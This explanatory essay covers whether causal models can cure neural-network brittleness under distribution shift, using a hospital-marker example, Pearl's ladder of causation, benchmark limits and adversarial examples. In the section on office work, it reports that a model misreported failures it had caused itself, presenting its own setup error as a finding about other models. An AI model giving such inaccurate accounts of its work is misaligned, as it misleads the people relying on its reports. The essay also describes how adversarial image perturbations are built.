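# Whether causal models can remedy the brittle failures of neural networks

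## Neural networks, shifting conditions and causal models

Neural networks are the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, from software that sorts photographs to chatbots. They learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many score very well on tests but fail when conditions change. For example, a network that finds pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays may do noticeably worse on another's. Some researchers think these failures happen because the networks lack a model of cause and effect. Others doubt this explanation, and some accept it but doubt that causal models would solve the problem. The debate draws on statistics, computer science and philosophy.

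### Fitting a function to examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its basic unit goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Engineers arrange these units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. In an X-ray classifier for pneumonia, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final output is the estimated chance of pneumonia, expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

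Training sets the weights. Someone collects n examples, each a pair of an input x and its correct label y, and chooses a loss function ℓ that grows as the prediction f(x) gets further from the label. The computer then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make the average loss small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training selects the function with the lowest average error on the pooled data. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Language models are trained the same way. Their input is a stretch of text and their label is the next word or piece of a word, so nobody has to annotate the text by hand.

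People want a network to have low error on new cases. Its average error on old cases is a good proxy for this if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, lists a shared source as the default assumption when a model is trained once and then used.

The usual way of testing networks rests on the same assumption. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let anyone do anything with the training set, and rank the resulting models by their scores on the test set. A fixed test set with known answers is called a benchmark. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard it as solved, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Such a score measures performance on one source of data. *The Emerging Science of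 Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the ranking of image classifiers tends to carry over from one dataset to another, but their scores do not, even when the datasets are similar.

### Two hospitals and their markers

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each contribute chest X-rays from 1,000 patients to one training set, and each prints its own marker in the corner of its films. At hospital A 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 10% do, so 500 of the 2,000 patients are ill. Of the patients with pneumonia, 80% show a shadow on the lung, and 20% of the other patients show a similar shadow for some other reason. All these numbers are invented.

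A network could learn to diagnose pneumonia whenever it detects the shadow, which would be correct for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients. It could do better by also using the marker. At hospital B, 180 patients with a shadow don't have pneumonia and only 80 do, so the most accurate policy is to diagnose pneumonia only when a shadow and marker A occur together. Then the hospitals' rates reverse, perhaps because patients from one district now go to the other hospital.

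| Rule for calling pneumonia | Correct at the original rates | Correct after the reversal | Pneumonias missed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 80% | 80% | 100 before, 100 after |
| Shadow and marker A | 85% | 70% | 180 before, 420 after |

Ordinary training favours the rule that uses the marker because its average error is lower. That rule would also do better on a test set drawn at random from the same two hospitals, but after the reversal the network misses more than four in five pneumonias. The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

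The example is based on a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and held out X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals for an external test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians lay on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

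They measured how much this mattered with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, so a good part of the pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart. On films from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

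Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates themselves. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored about the same on films from those hospitals (0.739) as on films from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on films from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are rough, but the two scores moved in opposite directions when only the rates had changed. Using films from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward films from emergency department films without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers.

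### What can change

A domain is a setting from which data come, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. Researchers classify shifts by which probabilities change, with X standing for the inputs and Y for the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook example is a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis and the same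 patient gets a different label. In a survey of medical imaging, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) add conditional shift, where P(X|Y) changes, for example because a new scanner renders the same tumour differently.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the three main definitions, each of which fixes some probabilities and leaves others unspecified. How a shift is classified also depends on which population one considers. Within hospital A, the reversal of rates is label shift, because pneumonia falls from 40% to 10% while sick lungs look the same as before. When the two hospitals are pooled, the overall pneumonia rate is 25% and half the films carry each marker, both before and after the reversal. But the chance of pneumonia given marker A falls from 40% to 10%. Someone monitoring only the overall pneumonia rate and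 the marker counts would miss this change.

Statisticians correct for covariate shift and label shift by giving more weight to training examples that are more common in the new setting, then retraining the model. This works only if their assumption about what has stayed the same is true and the training data include at least some examples of everything that occurs in the new setting. Without any such assumption, no correction is possible. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" now counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat, a switch that no amount of unlabelled data could reveal.

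The same textbook suggests that covariate shift is the natural assumption when X causes Y, and label shift when Y causes X, as when diseases (Y) cause symptoms (X). Choosing an assumption this way uses causal knowledge, whether or not the machine itself has any.

### Structural causal models

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has spent decades on a notation for causal knowledge. He used a barometer to explain why it is needed in a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. An equation that links the barometer's reading to the coming storm works equally well in both directions, so ordinary algebra cannot express that the storm makes the barometer fall and not the other way round.

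A structural causal model supplies the direction. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; one function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables serve as noise. For the two hospitals the functions are:

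- Hospital: A or B, by the toss of a fair coin.
- Marker: the letter of the hospital.
- Pneumonia: draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each patient. At hospital A the patient is ill if it falls below 0.4, at hospital B if it falls below 0.1.
- Shadow: by another random draw, present in 80% of the ill and 20% of the rest.

"Hospital" here stands for everything that comes with the building, especially who goes there. Each line is an instruction to compute one thing from others, and it works only in that direction. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: hospital to marker, hospital to pneumonia, and pneumonia to shadow.

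The shadow is an effect of the illness, so it is an anti-causal feature for a network that predicts pneumonia. A recent infection in the patient's household would be a causal feature, meaning an input that is a cause of the thing predicted. The marker is neither, because no arrow joins it and pneumonia. The two vary together because the hospital is a cause of both, which makes it a confounder.

In this model, the marker-reading network fails because the line for pneumonia changes when the rates reverse, while the other three lines stay the same. The chance of a shadow given pneumonia is 80% in both hospitals, before and after the reversal. A relation that stays the same in every domain considered is called invariant. The chance of pneumonia given marker A does change, because it depends on the line for pneumonia. Causal modellers generally assume that each line stays the same unless something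 acts on that line in particular, and much of the hope that causal models could cure brittleness depends on this assumption.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. In *The Book of Why*, a 2018 book for general readers, Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie call these levels the ladder of causation.

The lowest level is seeing, or association. It covers questions such as how likely pneumonia is, given that a film carries marker A. The answer, written P(pneumonia | marker = A), is 40%, which is the share of films with marker A that show pneumonia. Ordinary training produces estimates of this kind.

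The next level up is doing, or intervention. Suppose both hospitals start printing marker A on every film. Pearl writes the probability of pneumonia in this case as P(pneumonia | do(marker = A)), where do(X=x) means that someone sets X from outside, regardless of its usual causes. To compute it, we replace the line for the marker with the constant "A", leave the other lines alone, and run the model again. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from hospital to marker. The marker doesn't affect who has pneumonia, and half the patients still come from a hospital where 40% have it and half from one where 10% do, so the probability is 25%. A network that relied on the marker alone would give every patient a probability of 40%.

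Confusing seeing with doing can cost a business money. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, imagine a drugstore that lets a program set its prices. The program finds that toothpaste sales never varied with price in the past, so it recommends raising the price. Sales collapse. The previous manager had changed the price only when competitors did, so the records held no case of the store raising its price alone.

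The gap can even make a harmful treatment look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who are also naturally resistant to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it.

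The top level of the ladder, imagining, deals with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, we can ask whether a patient with pneumonia at hospital A would still have been ill if her film had carried marker B. Since she is ill, her random draw must have fallen below 0.4. Recomputing with the same draw but with marker B gives the same result, because the line for pneumonia does not use the marker. The question concerns only this patient, so the 25% from the level below does not answer it.

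Most counterfactuals are harder than this one, and no experiment can settle them directly, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. One example, in the invented drug population, is what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this share, about 2%, only because they wrote the model and know all of it.

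That qualification applies to the markers too. Hospital B never prints marker A, so no film in the training set shows what would happen if it did. A rival causal model could produce the same films in the same proportions. In this model, the marker is a token laid on the patient's chest, as at Zech's hospitals, hospital A's token gives off something that inflames the lungs, and the choice of hospital otherwise makes no difference. Using token A on everyone would then raise the pneumonia rate to 40%. People reject this model because of what they know about markers from sources other than the films. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions together fix its value. The 25% is identifiable if we assume that markers do not cause pneumonia, but not without some such assumption.

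### How the dispute began

The present argument dates from May 2018, when *The Book of Why* had just come out. Pearl had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for the probabilistic methods that he now considered insufficient. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," Quanta Magazine quoted him as saying. The remark was less dismissive in context than in later quotation. Pearl told the interviewer that he was very impressed, since nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems, but he complained that learning machines remained on the lowest level of the ladder. Three days after the interview, Pearl and Mackenzie connected this complaint to brittleness in the *Wall Street Journal*. They argued that these systems were prone to mistakes outside closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess, and that causal models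 would let them carry their skills into new situations.

In a September 2019 *New York Times* article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar argument, calling for systems that grasp time, space and causality "from the moment of their assembly" (Marcus and Davis, 2019). They observed that a child seeing a cheese grater for the first time can work out what the holes are for, which no existing program could do. Marcus and Davis wanted the basic concepts built in, whereas Pearl expected people to program the first models of reality, perhaps within ten years, and machines to propose their own models later and check them against evidence.

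J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, turned this into a debate about understanding. His paper *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021) quotes Pearl and then Marcus and Davis in its opening summary. Bishop rejects their shared premise that the remedy is to add a grasp of causality, arguing that computation cannot produce understanding of any kind.

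There are four main views. Pearl, Marcus and Davis hold that networks are brittle because they lack causal models, and that engineers should give them such models or the means to build them. Others hold that a system that copes well enough with enough changes must already have learned a causal model, even if no one intended it to. Sceptics object that causal methods need knowledge the data cannot supply, so whoever draws the causal graph must solve the hard part of the problem instead of the network. Bishop holds that no computer program understands anything, including cause and effect.

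## Why a high benchmark score does not show understanding

Bishop and the people he criticises could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a network understands anything, because "understand" has several meanings. One is reliable use, which is applying a concept correctly across tasks and under changed conditions. Another is having a model, which is holding an internal representation of how the subject works and deriving answers from it. Pearl, Marcus and Davis mostly mean this, and they expect reliable use to follow from it. The most demanding meaning is conscious grasp, which requires some experience of what the words or symbols mean.

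Reliable use is a matter of behaviour, so a test could measure it directly if the questions covered enough tasks and conditions. A score is weaker evidence of an internal model, since a table of the right answers would get full marks on any fixed test without modelling anything. We can infer a student's conscious grasp of a subject from exam marks only because we already assume that students have experiences, and we cannot assume this about a network, however high its score.

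Benchmarks therefore have their best chance with reliable use. Even there, a high score can mislead in several ways.

### Cues that work on the test

On a test set from the two invented hospitals, the rule that uses the marker scores 85%, compared with 80% for the rule that uses only the shadow. Testing on a million more films from the same hospitals would only make the 85% estimate more precise.

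Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They noted that researchers in comparative psychology, education and linguistics knew of related problems, so shortcut learning may be common to all learners, living or artificial. For example, a pupil might notice that the longest answer in a multiple-choice test is usually right.

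In ordinary training, networks learn to use the marker because it lowers the average error, but they can learn a shortcut even without that advantage. According to research that *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises, networks tend to learn an easy cue instead of the features that make up the object when the cue is enough to classify the training pictures correctly.

A benchmark's test set usually comes from the same source as its training set, so any cue that predicts the answer in one also predicts it in the other. A model's reliance on such cues shows up only when someone tests it on data from another source, as Zech and colleagues did with the chest X-rays from Indiana.

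### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the hospital example, the training data favoured one rule over the other. Often the data favour neither, and which rule the model learns is a matter of chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score together do not single out one model. They showed that models with equally good scores on an ordinary test could behave quite differently under stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions.

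Suppose that hospital A's X-ray machine also gives its films a lighter tone. Training starts from random weights, so one run might learn the rule "shadow and marker A" and another "shadow and light tone". The marker and the tone always occur together, so the two networks give the same answer for every film and both score 85%. Then hospital A buys the same machine as hospital B, and every film comes out dark. The network that uses the marker still scores 85%. The network that uses the tone now diagnoses nobody with pneumonia, so it misses all 500 cases but is still correct for the 1,500 of 2,000 patients who are not ill, which gives it a score of 75%.

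A tester could not have distinguished these two networks using any film from the old machines. The tester would have needed a reason to suspect that tone mattered, and would then have had to alter it in some films.

### Leaked questions and tuned systems

Companies train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are published, so the training data may include the questions and their answers. If 30% of the questions have leaked and a model recalls the answers to all of them, it will score 72% even if it can answer only 60% of the others. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) points out that outsiders can rarely check for leaks because the companies keep their models and training data closed.

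One way to check whether a high score reflects understanding is to change the questions. Several groups did this with GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Some changed the names and numbers, others reordered the facts, and one tried to repeat the process that produced the original questions. Leeb and colleagues report that models were generally sensitive to such changes. This work dates from 2024 or earlier, so it shows that scores can be inflated but not how inflated current scores are.

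A score can also be too high even when no question has leaked. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4% on average, and the team will publish that one even though it is no better than the others. Developers can also train for the test itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say this sometimes happens and compare it to teaching to the SAT in high school.

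Users of a benchmark often cannot tell how good it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Tests made for people

Many of the exams people give to language models were written for students. An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, but we trust it because students misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions are enough to expose the mistake.

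Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this into a formal argument. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that only the correct interpretation in H can pass:

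if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A good exam contains a keystone, a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by interpreting the concept correctly. The exam also works for language models if their possible interpretations are the same as people's. If those interpretations include mistakes that no person makes, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

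To find out how common it is, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked each model to define the concept, reasoning that a person who can define a haiku clearly can also recognise and write one. The model then judged whether examples fitted the concept, produced an example under given constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit.

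The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when their definitions were correct, they got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also misjudged 27.5% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a potemkin rate of 0.55 because they double the error rate on this task so that pure guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

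The researchers also had each model write text that did or did not fit a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text fitted. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, more than GPT-4o did, so a model can be consistent and still apply a concept badly.

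These rates call for caution, partly because a single definition is a weak keystone. Few teachers would credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula before seeing the pupil use it. Mancoridis and colleagues accepted this and simulated stricter keystones that also required several correctly judged examples, but the models' later answers improved only modestly. Their response to the worry that people might fail the same tasks was weaker. They gave examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but scores from human participants would have been more convincing, because the argument depends on a comparison with people. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychology concepts, experts labeled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

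A more recent experiment suggests that the gap between stating what a character knows and using that knowledge depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of food that is mouldy inside. A model might correctly say that she does not know about the mould, then predict that she will complain to the shop before opening the packet. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model recognised 99.4% of the mental states but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using them. On OpenToM, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third benchmark a Qwen model did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. The researchers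 also recovered part of the lost accuracy by intervening, so some of the ability was present but unused.

### Index scores and office work

The best models now get near-perfect scores on many benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.

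Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard.

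In the previous round, in October, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores on some very hard tests, but it made a mistake about cause and effect when they asked it to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on the length of the other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it reported these failures as an important finding about those models.

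Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software. Epoch's set of work tasks is small, with 11 in the October round, and reflects the needs of one organisation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, but judged it poor at software engineering. The models' ranking depends on the kind of work, which is a reason not to read an index score as a measure of general understanding.

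AI systems do worse on paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, in which human judges compare each result with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, the highest rate up to then. The best system at the test's launch had managed 2.5%. A project can fail because of a damaged file as easily as a misunderstood brief, so the low rates are better evidence that the systems are unreliable in general than that they lack any particular concept.

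### Evaluations as experiments

Leeb and colleagues think testers should borrow the methods of causal inference. They give an example in which ordinary marking, which checks only the final answer, would give a chatbot full credit despite its faulty reasoning. A man collecting protection money needs $10,000, gets $800 at each stop and takes ten minutes to reach the next one. At 4:30, he wants to know whether he can finish in time to eat before 7:00. He can, because he needs thirteen stops, which take about two hours. The chatbot calculated that he would need three hours and twenty minutes, which would take him to 7:50, but still told him that he could eat before 7:00.

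The claim that a model answered correctly for the right reasons is a claim about what caused the answer. A benchmark score is on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder of causation, because the tester only observes how often the model answers a given set of questions correctly. Testing a causal claim requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

This is easy to do with the hospital networks. We can print marker A on all 2,000 films, count the pneumonia diagnoses, and then do the same with marker B. A shadow appears on 700 films, from 400 patients with pneumonia and 300 without. The network that uses the marker diagnoses pneumonia in all 700 of these patients under do(marker = A) and in none under do(marker = B), a difference of 35 percentage points across the 2,000 films. The network that uses only the shadow diagnoses 700 both times, a difference of zero. The network that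 uses the marker would still score higher on an ordinary test set from the two hospitals.

Leeb and colleagues state a similar condition for text. If a word should not matter, replacing only that word should leave the average answer unchanged. They note that replacing even one word may alter the meaning of the whole text, as when "very" becomes "not" in a film review. The tester must therefore know which changes should not affect the correct answer.

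A causal graph can prevent a wrong conclusion. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic better with numbers that were common in their training data. A tester who never looked at that data would see only that the models made more mistakes with some numbers, and might conclude that those numbers were inherently harder. Drawing a graph prompts the tester to ask what else could influence the result. It also helps the tester see what remains unproved. Razeghi and colleagues found a correlation, and some third factor, plausibly roundness, might make certain numbers both common and easy. Testing whether frequency is the cause would require changing how often the numbers occur in the training data and training the model again.

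Researchers can apply the same approach inside a network by switching off or editing a component and checking whether the answer changes, which shows whether it depends on that component. Such experiments can provide evidence that a system has a model of its subject, which a benchmark score alone cannot.

Leeb and colleagues concede that the available data usually fit many causal graphs, and recommend starting with an imperfect graph and revising it. Experimental tests are also limited because testers try only the changes they think of. A tester has to suspect the marker before printing a different one, so the test still depends on the tester's causal knowledge.

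### Theorems that nobody had proved

None of this shows that the systems lack understanding, and their defenders also have evidence that does not come from benchmarks. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

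Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released a much larger set of 372 results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate solutions than a standard method provides is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title mocks the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine the text they have seen.

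The usual reasons for distrusting a score do not apply here. The models could not have memorized proofs that did not exist when they were trained. Shortcuts do not help either, because Lean rejects any argument with a false step, however much it resembles a real proof. Lean's check also does not depend on assumptions about the kinds of mistakes people make. In at least one case, repeating expert opinion would not have been enough. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right classical function. OpenAI's model proved that it could, although most experts had expected the opposite.

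Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that its proof relied on an entirely new code, which she called "some crazy recursive construction". She also found the paper almost unreadable, with many irrelevant citations. At that point, humans had understood hardly any of the 372 proofs.

These proofs are strong evidence that the models understand mathematics, in the sense of using its concepts reliably, because the models applied those concepts correctly in situations that no one had met before. But successes alone do not show how often the same system fails. A system that makes many attempts and keeps those that pass the checker can prove great theorems while being wrong most of the time. Outside mathematics, the record at Epoch shows that skill with proofs does not guarantee sound judgement about an experiment.

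The case for an internal model has also grown stronger, because it is hard to see how a system could build a long, original proof without representing the objects in it in some way. But we cannot tell from a correct proof what that representation is, or whether the system would use it on other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the mathematical successes with earlier tests in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, and treats the science as unsettled.

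The proofs do not address conscious understanding. The proof checker Lean can verify the whole argument, and nobody thinks that Lean experiences what the symbols mean. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment about following rules for symbols without knowing what they mean. Someone persuaded by it can accept every theorem and still deny that the machine understands any of them.

The proofs also provide little evidence about the failures that started this dispute. A theorem remains true when the hospital or the X-ray machine changes. In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie complained about mistakes outside closed worlds with fixed rules, whereas formal mathematics is one of those closed worlds.

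## How neural networks fail when conditions change

Most uses of neural networks depend on conditions that can change, and networks fail under such changes in several ways. A model of cause and effect might prevent failures that come from misleading correlations, but it may do little about failures with other causes, such as blurred pictures.

### Medical images from a new hospital

Zech and colleagues showed that real networks learn cues like the marker in the invented hospitals. Networks still perform worse when moved to a different hospital, though the reason is often harder to find.

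Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The better network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas the NIH's labels came from an automatic search of written reports.

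The network still ranked patients well at Stanford. But a diagnosis also needs a threshold, the score above which the network reports a finding, and the NIH thresholds worked poorly at Stanford. The network detected 42% of the films with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but only one of 121 at Stanford.

A change in how common oedema is cannot explain this by itself, because if that were the only change (pure label shift), the network would catch the same share of patients with oedema as before. Either the Stanford films looked different, or the radiologists there used the label differently. The direction of the X-ray beam is a possible cause. Among the Stanford films with a recorded direction, 84% had the beam entering from the front, which is usual for patients too ill to stand, compared with 38% at the NIH.

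Networks applied to new data may miss more disease or wrongly diagnose more healthy patients, though some lose little accuracy. In *NeuroPlast*, a network trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou still detected 99% of pneumonias in a database from Qatar and Bangladesh, but it also diagnosed pneumonia in about 41% of the healthy patients. A skin cancer network found 45% of melanomas in pictures from Vienna but only 19% in pictures from Barcelona. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, reports that accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% in one study, while in another the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

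A causal graph describes the marker's failure completely. It could also describe a new scanner or a sicker group of patients as a change to one equation in the structural causal model. But someone would first have to know which equation had changed, and the Stanford results alone do not show this.

### Noise, blur and new cameras

Neural networks can also fail when a picture becomes grainy, blurred or dark, even if no cue reverses. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but very badly on others. Training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare them for noise that changes every pixel slightly. A network fits the fine detail of its training pictures, and each kind of noise disturbs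 that detail differently.

Several such changes occur together when wildlife cameras are in different places, because the angle, lighting and background all differ. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. They scored the networks by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and gives every species equal weight. The score was 47.0 on new pictures from the same cameras and 31.0 on pictures from cameras in other places.

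The usual defence is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as rotated or recoloured ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods and found that simple augmentation did best overall. The wildlife pictures remained hard, and GPT-4o, a general model not trained on them, got about 52% of them right.

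A causal graph can correctly represent a new camera as a change in how an animal's presence affects the picture, but the graph contains no information about what a fox looks like through fog. The background creates a different problem. Location influences both the scenery and which species live there, so a network can use the scenery as a shortcut for identifying the species.

### Tiny deliberate alterations

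Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make a network misclassify it. They searched for a small change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and got a network to label a school bus an ostrich. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different pictures.

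Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a unit with n inputs and weights wᵢ. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the unit's weighted sum changes by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so tiny changes of size ε to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size, deliberate changes to n inputs shift the output √n times as much as typical random noise does, or about 388 times as much for this picture.

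Adversarial attacks also work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed a pattern for a toy turtle that would fool a network across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, then 3D-printed the turtle. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two.

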